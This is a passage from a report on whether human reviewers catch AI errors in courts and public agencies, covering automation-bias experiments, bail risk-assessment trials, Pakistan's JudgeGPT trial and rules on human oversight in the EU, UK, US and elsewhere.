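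The students still rejected the wrong advice most of the time. Those who made more errors also tended to rate the AI as more accurate. This could be because trust leads people to accept mistakes, but the students gave their ratings afterwards, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had not noticed that it was wrong.

In a second experiment with 199 people, participants first classified 60 pictures and then another 25 without any recommendations. Those who had used the biased system kept making its errors on the last 25. Similarly, caseworkers who have spent a year with software that wrongly counts holiday pay as income might continue to count it after their agency switches the software off. They would also be poor auditors of the old decisions, because they may have learned the same mistake.

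The effect extends beyond pictures of cells. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, in several kinds of task. But these experiments are quite different from legal work. A caseworker has more training than a first-year student and more reason to be careful. Her errors are also harder to notice, because a wrong inference in a 50-page file is less obvious than the colour of a picture.

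Experiments on criminal risk have found that people make limited use of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 study by Green and Chen, who asked participants to predict defendants' behaviour with or without a risk score. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still significantly less accurately than the score alone, so they must have departed from it in many cases where it was right. The advice also affected Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

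In another 2019 study in the same review, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In many of the other cases, they may already have agreed with it. Neither result establishes how people respond to wrong advice, and the field evidence on real judges also points to modest effects.

### Following only the advice that fits

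A reviewer may follow a machine's advice when it confirms what she already believes and override it when it does not, a pattern called selective adherence. The overall override rate can then look acceptable even when human review gives some groups no protection from wrong advice.

Suppose an official reviews fraud warnings about 100 Dutch parents and 100 foreign parents, and half of the warnings in each group are wrong. She investigates the Dutch parents carefully and cancels all 50 wrong warnings, but she finds the warnings about foreign parents believable and cancels none. She has overridden 25 percent of all the warnings, which looks like active supervision, but her review has made the system more discriminatory.

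Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias in decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

That conclusion depends on a narrow definition of automation bias, because the experiment tested whether participants deferred more to a machine than to a person. If both groups followed a wrong prediction equally often, the experiment would find no automation bias, even though those participants had made a mistake. A teacher who loses her job because of a wrong prediction is no better off if officials would have trusted a human expert just as much.

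In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. This was shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can avoid the pattern but may not keep doing so once public attention fades.

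*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They were more inclined to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This helps when the officer is right and the system is wrong. But a fair and accurate system cannot correct an officer's prejudice if the officer ignores recommendations that conflict with his intuition.

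### Law students with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues tested how people use AI advice on real court files. Their Default Assistant first searches the file for pages relevant to each legal requirement and copies out quotes and tables. The software then looks for each quote in the original document and discards any it cannot find. After that, a language model writes a recommendation with links to the passages it used.

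The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers judged the answers against the majority view of three trained assistants who had examined each case independently.

Students with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, reported an accuracy gain of 5.6 percent. The table shows how often each group, and the assistant alone, reached the correct answer.

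| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
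| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request does not exceed the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which involve searching many pages for a particular fact. On six of the seven requirements, the students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, which would not have happened if they had simply copied its answers.

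The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues found this over-reliance across the requirements, although it affected few cases in each. The benefit from correct advice outweighed the harm.

A tool can improve reviewers' average accuracy and still leave some people worse off. Suppose reviewers working alone get 85 percent of cases right. With a tool, they get 97 percent right when its advice is correct and 50 percent right when it is wrong. If the tool is correct in 95 percent of cases, their overall accuracy rises to 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 50, or about 95 percent. But a person whose case is among the 5 percent the tool gets wrong has a 50 percent chance of a correct decision instead of 85 percent. With these invented numbers, a tool that is right less than about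 three-quarters of the time would lower overall accuracy.

The consequences also depend on the kind of mistake. If the assistant wrongly reports a defect, a reviewer who believes it delays a valid claim. If the assistant misses a defect, the court may order someone to pay a debt that the creditor has not proved. The study's figures on over-reliance combine both kinds of mistake, so they do not show how often students missed a defect because the assistant had missed it.

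When claims were defective, students generally did about as well or better with the assistant. In 11 reviews, the claim had a defect that should have ruled out a default judgment. Students alone rejected the claim in eight of these, and students with the assistant in nine. In 18 reviews, the creditor had requested more than the original claim allowed, which students noticed 11 times alone and 17 times with the assistant. Students with the assistant did slightly worse only on debtors' addresses, where they found 12 of 19 defects instead of 13, and a difference of one could easily be chance.

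The court's experience may differ from the students'. Its staff know the work better, but they have four minutes for each case, while the students had ten. Staff would also use the assistant for months rather than for a single four-hour session, so their trust in it would have more time to grow. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court that could show whether staff check less carefully over time.

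They also replaced the defendants' names with names that signal different races and genders, and found almost no change in the assistant's accuracy. But this tested only the software. Reviewers might still show selective adherence by checking the assistant's advice more carefully for some defendants than for others.

### Which remedies work?

The evidence for explanations, the most obvious remedy, is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. It also cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) that found no significant effect on how well people performed with AI. In the experiment with Dutch police officers, explanations had no effect on trust. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reviewer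 any new way to check it.

Warnings have worked better, at least in the laboratory. Vicente and Matute repeated their tissue task with 175 students, telling one group that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was correct 80 percent of the time. Although these statements are equivalent, the students told the error rate followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to adopt the bias.

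In a third experiment, people who received AI advice with a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The AI in these experiments was deliberately biased, however, and a warning might be enough to make advice from a more accurate tool useful overall. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since a caseworker who sees the same warning on every file may soon stop reading it.

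In research cited by Vicente and Matute, participants who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less often. Such caution could also lead reviewers to reject good advice. An agency could reduce this risk by training staff on both correct and incorrect outputs, so that they learn which mistakes to expect.

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the machine's output. Schlegel advises judges to review the record and hear the arguments before turning to AI. He also suggests that they first try it on questions they can already answer. This is one judge's opinion, not an experimental result, but it addresses anchoring directly because the judge starts from her own reading of the case. It may do less against selective adherence, since the police officers in the Dutch experiment already had a view and followed the advice that matched it.

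Quoted sources are a promising remedy because they let reviewers check an AI's answer more quickly. Worledge and colleagues based the design of their assistant on earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they could compare it with the evidence. Their own results are encouraging, but they compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had no assistant. To isolate the effect of the quotes, they would need a third group that saw the same recommendations without the quotes.

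Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students that also suggests reviewers should stay close to the original text. The students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A highlighted document still contains the passages the AI did not highlight, so the reader can notice what it missed.

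Quotes, like page references in an asylum summary, do less to prevent errors of omission. The Default Assistant retrieves only four or ten pages for each check. A fixed list of questions may help, because the reviewer has to answer each one even if the machine has flagged nothing. Both groups of students had such a list, and Worledge and colleagues think it may partly explain why even those without the assistant rejected more bad claims than the court had. In an asylum case, the list could include the question "When did the police last look for the applicant?" A caseworker who found no answer in the summary would then have to check the transcript.

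## What happens when real judges are given AI advice?

Judges who receive AI advice in real cases seem to change their decisions only slightly, and the best trial so far found no improvement in their accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns risk assessment instruments, which give the judge a score or a short recommendation. Researchers know much less about judges who use a language model for research and drafting, although a large trial in Pakistan reported results in July 2026.

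### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How accurately does the tool predict what it is supposed to predict?
- Does the tool predict better than a judge?
- Does a judge with the tool decide better than a judge without it?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose a formula is right in 75 percent of cases and a judge in 70 percent. The court gains nothing from the formula if the judge ignores it, and gains little if she usually follows its advice but most of the advice she rejects is correct.

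The judge and the formula also use different information. A formula uses only recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. A judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, but tiredness or a defendant's manner can mislead her. Ideally, she would add information the formula lacks, and its advice would make her decisions more consistent.

### How accurate are risk scores?

The share of correct predictions can be a misleading measure. If only 5 percent of defendants commit a violent crime after release, a formula that rates everyone as safe is right 95 percent of the time, yet it never identifies a dangerous person.

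Researchers therefore often use a measure called the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the formula gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed a court date than to a randomly chosen one who attended. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six instruments used before trial found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing instruments, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and from 0.42 to 0.82 across all studies. If we pair a person who had the predicted outcome, such as reoffending, with one who did not, an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the two in the wrong order in about 30 of every 100 pairs. The instruments' scores are informative, but a judge who treated them as reliable forecasts about individuals would often be wrong.

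The AUC also does not determine how high a score must be before a court calls someone high-risk. A lower threshold flags more people who would miss court, but also more who would attend. The AUC does not show whether about 30 percent of people with a predicted risk of 30 percent miss court, and few studies check this.

A formula can also meet one standard of fairness and fail another. Suppose 20 of 100 people in group A would miss court, and 40 of 100 in group B. The formula flags 24 people in group A and 48 in group B, and half the flags in each group are correct. It therefore flags 60 percent of those who would miss court in each group. But it also wrongly flags 12 of the 80 people in group A who would have appeared (15 percent), and 24 of the 60 in group B (40 percent). When groups differ in how often people miss court, no imperfect formula can equalise all three of these rates at once.

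### Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done

To find out whether a formula is more accurate than a judge, researchers need to know which was right when they disagreed. If the judge releases someone the formula rated as dangerous, the person's later behaviour provides some evidence, but if she jails someone the formula rated as safe, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

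The behaviour of released defendants with the same score cannot reliably fill the gap, because the judge may have jailed the others for reasons the score does not reflect. Suppose two men have identical scores, and the judge jails one because he threatened a witness in the corridor. If the other behaves well after release, we can infer little about how the jailed man would have behaved.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) used differences between judges to reduce this problem. The court assigned cases at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar groups of defendants. The researchers could therefore use the extra people lenient judges released to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges might have behaved. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to try different assumptions.

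In simulations, a machine learning model could have reduced misconduct by defendants, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent. The judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious.

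These results show that a good model could predict misconduct better than judges. But no judge used this model, so the study cannot show whether its advice would have improved their decisions.

### The Public Safety Assessment trial

The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula combines these scores with other information and recommends cash bail or release without a deposit.

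*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial there. The judge saw the assessment in randomly selected cases and made the final decision in all of them.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare errors without knowing what every defendant would have done. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group, and k of them would return to court if released without bail. Nobody knows k, but it should be about the same in both groups. The invented results are:

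| | Released and returned | Released and missed court | Unnecessary bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the assessment | 60 | 15 | k − 60 |
| Judge with the assessment | 63 | 12 | k − 63 |

In this example, the assessment prevents three missed court dates and three unnecessary bail orders, whatever k is.

In the real trial, showing the assessment to the judge did not significantly change the overall error rate, the rate of unnecessary bail or the rate of releases followed by misconduct. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large effect is unlikely.

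The judge did respond to the advice, though only a little, as percentages calculated from the trial's counts show:

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge released without bail when the formula recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

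Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. In the version of the trial's data that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2024, judges who had not seen the recommendations agreed with them 70 percent of the time. A formula's recommendation often matches a judge's decision because both are based on the same criminal record. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points.

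The formula alone would have been harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and the analysis found that following it automatically would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often, especially for non-white defendants. The judge's power to reject the advice therefore protected defendants, although seeing the advice did not make the judge better at deciding when to reject it.

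Whether the judge or the formula does better overall depends partly on how bad an unnecessary bail order is considered to be, compared with a missed court date or a new crime. For missed court dates, the judge does clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crimes, the threshold is only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested.

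They also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. Llama 3 did not have the rest of the case file, and its result is weak evidence about newer models.

An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the assessment, despite its small overall effect, made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

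The results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. The trial took place in a single county and measured errors in setting bail, which does not always lead to jail because some defendants can pay.

### Which judges override well?

Overriding an algorithm helps only if the judge has a better basis for the decision than the algorithm provides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) in which some judges made better bail decisions than the algorithm recommended. The researchers then went through the case reports and collected facts that the algorithm had not used.

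The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of misconduct. Both groups used extra information, but the better judges seem to have chosen facts that were more relevant. The study covered 62 judges, so these patterns are only suggestive.

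Overrides can also introduce bias. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a Virginia tool that identifies low-risk offenders who might avoid prison. Judges often departed from its advice, and this was linked to longer sentences for Black defendants. Other departures, linked to age, marital status and employment, made sentences more lenient. The racial difference may reflect bias, but judges may also have known relevant facts that the researchers did not.

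If a court records judges' reasons for overriding a tool, it can check those reasons against later results. A judge who keeps citing out-of-state addresses could then learn that they are a poor reason to jail someone.

### Is there evidence of over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on risk scores. Judges often override the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac found that the Virginia instrument's influence declined over time, whereas it should have grown if judges had become complacent.

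The Wisconsin trial supports this conclusion. If judges relied too much on the formula, the clearest sign would be more unnecessary bail in the cases where it recommended bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at these cases separately and again found no significant change in errors.

But there are few good studies, and most cover a handful of instruments in the United States. An analysis of 22 observational studies linked risk assessment to less incarceration and less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for studies that follow judges for longer. They also note that workload affects how people respond to advice, so judges in an overworked court might over-rely on it more than these studies found.

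Most of the evidence is also about simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, appears to use weights that were estimated with a standard statistical method and rounded to whole numbers. Judges might trust a more accurate tool more, which would help when the tool is right but could do more harm when it is wrong.

### A chatbot for judges in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with Pakistan's judiciary. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models with retrieval-augmented generation, finding passages by keyword search in about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Judges can open these passages through footnotes.

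About half of Pakistan's trial judges volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,559 participants to three groups:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law |

Training greatly increased use. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent an average of about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had access but took the general course.

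Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges received access and the JudgeGPT course in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this led to 1,848 additional resolved cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total.

This estimate comes from comparing changes in districts with larger and smaller shares of trained judges. The researchers could not use the three groups because the court data end in December 2024 and the two smaller groups did not start until February 2025. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the course. The share of trained judges also depends on how many volunteered, and a district with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. Districts with different shares looked similar before the trial, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

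The size of the effect is also surprising. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20 percent is four judges. Those four would each have to resolve about nine more cases a week to account for the 1,848 extra cases, but trained judges sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. One prompt can produce a template for many cases, and the course may have improved their work in other ways. Still, other courts should not expect the same gain until another trial has found it too.

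### What judges delegated to JudgeGPT

The researchers used the chat logs to classify what judges asked for. On average, 40 percent of a judge's requests were general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family case. Judges asked JudgeGPT to improve existing text in about 17 percent of requests, to write new text in 15 percent and to find legal sources in 12 percent. In about 8 percent, they asked how to decide a particular case.

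Mehmood and colleagues also classified requests by how much of the judge's role each one handed over. In about 18 percent, the judge delegated a central part of the work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasoning with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

Compared with the general course, the JudgeGPT course shifted requests towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where hallucinations are a greater risk. Judges who took it also more often made the decision themselves and asked the chatbot to put it into words. This is encouraging because judges can check edits to their own text more easily than answers to questions they cannot answer themselves.

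But these results are shares of requests, and trained judges sent about eight times as many requests as judges who took the general course. Training can therefore make the typical request safer and still increase the total number of risky ones. Suppose a judge with the general course sends 25 requests and delegates a central part of the work in 20 percent of them, or five. A trained judge who sends 212 requests and delegates in only 10 percent would do so about 21 times.

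### Why appeals and writing scores do not measure correctness

Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that faster work led to more appeals. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by less than 1 percent of that average. The fall was only weakly significant, and it was not significant after the strictest statistical corrections. The data cover appeals within the trial courts, and decisions by higher courts will take years to appear.

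An appeal rate measures how often people challenge decisions, which depends on their money and legal knowledge as well as on the decision. A well-written judgment may also persuade the losing side that an appeal is hopeless, even if the judgment is wrong.

Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If one in five people with a wrong decision appeals, and one in 100 with a correct one, there are about 20 appeals. The court then starts using AI and gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, but the judgments are so convincing that only one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals. If people with correct decisions appeal as often as before, there are now 19 appeals, so the appeal rate has fallen slightly although the number of wrong decisions has doubled.

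The trial also measured the quality of written judgments. A GPT model compared the clarity, facts and legal reasoning of judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later judgment better about 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and its course, compared with 42 percent for judges without access. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the judgments may not be typical of the judges' work because the judges submitted them as part of the course.

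Two Pakistani lawyers rated a sample of the same pairs. They agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73.0 percent. This suggests the score reflects some of what lawyers value in a judgment. But someone who reads only the judgment cannot tell whether it left out a witness or misstated a date.

The researchers estimate that JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. That estimate values a wrongly decided case the same as a correctly decided one. Researchers could measure correctness by having independent judges decide a random sample of the cases again from the full files, without telling them the first result or whether the first judge had used AI.

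### Would judges treat a draft judgment like a score?

The reassuring evidence about risk scores may not apply to draft judgments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded document generation from their review. The Pakistani trial studied a tool that can draft, but it did not test whether judges noticed the tool's mistakes.

It takes more work to reject a draft than a score. A judge who disagrees with a recommendation for cash bail can order release, whereas a judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft may have to write a new one. A score is also open to fewer kinds of error. It can overestimate a risk or be based on a wrong criminal record, but it cannot contain an invented precedent or witness. The rulings that US judges withdrew in 2025 show that such inventions can get past a judge's chambers, though they don't show how often this happens.

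Researchers can also check a risk score against later events. If many people rated low-risk miss court, the formula is poor. When a judge accepts a wrong reading of a contract, no later event exposes the mistake unless someone appeals or reopens the case.

A draft has the advantage of giving reasons and citations that a judge can check, while a bare score offers little to check except the data behind it. Drafting tools may also be safer when the judge has already decided the case and wants help with the wording, as many of the trained judges in Pakistan did.

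The deposit case from earlier in this report shows why the order of work matters. Suppose a tool gives the judge only a 70 percent probability that the landlord is in the right. She still has to write the ruling, and to apply the exception she must state when he posted the list. That gives her a reason to look at the envelope, where she will find the late postmark. If she instead starts with a finished draft that gives the date as 28 June, she can sign it without checking the envelope.

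## What must a human reviewer do, and does the requirement work?

Most rules on AI in courts and public agencies require a person to review the output or make the final decision, but few specify how that person should check the output. A judge who signs a draft that gives 28 June as the posting date has made the final decision, even if she never checked the date against the envelope. Human review prevents wrong decisions only if reviewers find the errors, and agencies can often comply with the rules without measuring whether reviewers find them.

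### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. It also includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, or to examine asylum claims. Tools that only do narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt. A supplier might argue that this exemption covers a program that summarises files, although a summary that leaves out a fact can change the decision.

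Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it.

The article requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make oversight possible. It does not require a judge to compare a draft with the file, and it sets no minimum time per case. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

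Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot control how much time a court gives its staff to check a file.

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, so a draft judgment does not need a second reviewer. Even for biometric identification, the law can waive the two-person check in police, border and asylum work.

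Courts and agencies do not have to comply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The AI Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people. It would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt.

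### When is a score already the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions even when the software follows fixed rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

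The word "solely" creates a loophole. An agency could tell an official to click "approve" on every result and then claim that a person had made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A person refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA withheld the details and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

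The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits official who nearly always follows a fraud score, but agreement alone would not prove that she relies on it. A better test is whether officials decide similar cases differently when they cannot see the score. In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing the recommendation changed few of the judge's decisions, so the judge did not rely on it heavily.

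The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, permit solely automated decisions in many more situations, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A person affected can comment on the decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful.

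Under both laws, the special protections for automated decisions no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, so agencies have a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer achieves little. If the power to reject a result counts as meaningful involvement, a caseworker who skims an AI summary may be enough to remove those protections. Requiring her to read the evidence would make it harder for an agency to use her as a formality.

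Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this problem because it also covers systems that only assist officials, including rule-based ones. Federal departments must assign each system to one of four levels, based on how serious its effects are and how easily they can be reversed. A human must make the final decision at the upper two levels, while the system may decide alone at the lower two. This focuses human attention on the highest-stakes cases, but the human can still approve a wrong result.

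### Rules for judges

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about medical costs for an autistic child. The judge had asked ChatGPT whether such a child was exempt from certain fees and had included its answers in his decision.

The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It said that judges must be open about their use of AI, verify its answers and not let it replace their own reasoning. It ordered the judiciary's governing council to produce guidelines.

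Deciding a case before using AI to draft the ruling is sensible, but an appeal court usually has only the judge's word that the decision came first. AI may also have influenced the decision before the drafting stage. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, but usually starts preparing for a hearing with an AI-generated timeline. If a timeline left out an important fact, such as a late postmark, the decision could be wrong before anyone asked for a draft.

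US federal judges have guidance on AI instead of binding rules. A letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarises the interim guidance of 31 July 2025. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that they independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose its use.

Nothing appears to have replaced this guidance. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the judiciary's AI task force has prepared 30 recommendations and may issue more guidance within a year. Efforts to write formal rules for AI have run into disputes over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

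California has a binding rule, but it does not cover the most important use of AI, which is by judges deciding cases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), courts that allow generative AI must adopt a policy requiring reasonable steps to verify its output. This policy must cover court staff, but it covers judges only for work other than deciding cases. Under a separate standard, judges deciding cases "should" take such steps, including for material others prepared for them. New York's interim policy covers judges and other staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025).

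California judges may still face consequences if they ignore the standard. Judge Yvonne Campos told a conference that the appeal court in the dog custody case had warned judges they could face discipline for signing AI-generated work without checking it (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

California's governor signed a stricter law for lawyers, Senate Bill 574, on 30 September 2026. Like most California laws signed that year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI in any document they submit to a court. They may not file a paper unless a responsible lawyer has personally verified every citation in it. The law seems to cover proposed orders too, so it could have applied to the lawyer who put two fictional cases into the order against her own client.

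Lawmakers weakened two parts of the bill before passing it, including the duty to check citations. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The final law omits the word "read", so a lawyer might argue that it is enough to confirm that a case exists, even though this doesn't show whether the case supports the point it is cited for.

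The bill would also have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped them research or draft a ruling, had used generative AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), lawmakers agreed to replace this duty with a review of the judicial standard every two years. The final law requires a review but sets no interval. Judges therefore need only consider disclosing that AI drafted a ruling, although lawyers must disclose AI use in their motions.

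Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 makes more distinctions between uses of AI. Ferrari and colleagues explain that it bans some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. Judges may use generative AI to help draft rulings, but they must review the text and remain fully responsible for it. They can choose whether to mention AI in the ruling.

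### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies require. The policies assume that a reviewer will notice and correct an algorithm's errors, but research suggests that people do this unreliably.

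Green mainly worries that human review makes a faulty system look acceptable. Suppose an agency wants to use software that wrongly rejects one in ten benefit claims. Lawmakers would probably refuse to let it decide alone, but they agree when the agency promises that no rejection will take effect without a caseworker's approval. If the caseworker has two minutes per claim and misses most of the mistakes, her role has helped the agency introduce the software without correcting most of its errors.

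Requiring human review also lets the agency blame the caseworker who approved a wrongful rejection, even though her managers bought the software and set her workload.

Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The system would then need democratic approval before the agency could introduce it.

The Los Angeles audit supports part of his case, since court staff missed every defective debt claim in the sample even without an AI recommendation to mislead them. But human review can help. The Wisconsin judge avoided unnecessary bail orders that the formula would have imposed, and law students rejected many of the Default Assistant's mistakes.

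### When review can work

Defenders of human review can reply that Green's argument applies to bad working conditions, not to review itself. A reviewer needs four things:

- Time to check the output. Los Angeles court staff have less than half the time per debt case that the law students had.
- The original sources. An asylum caseworker who sees only a summary cannot discover that it leaves out a police visit.
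- Authority to change the result. Staff at the Australian benefits service complained that they could not check Robodebt's results against evidence people had already supplied.
- Measured error rates, for both the tool and the people who review it, because agreement rates do not show how many errors reviewers catch.

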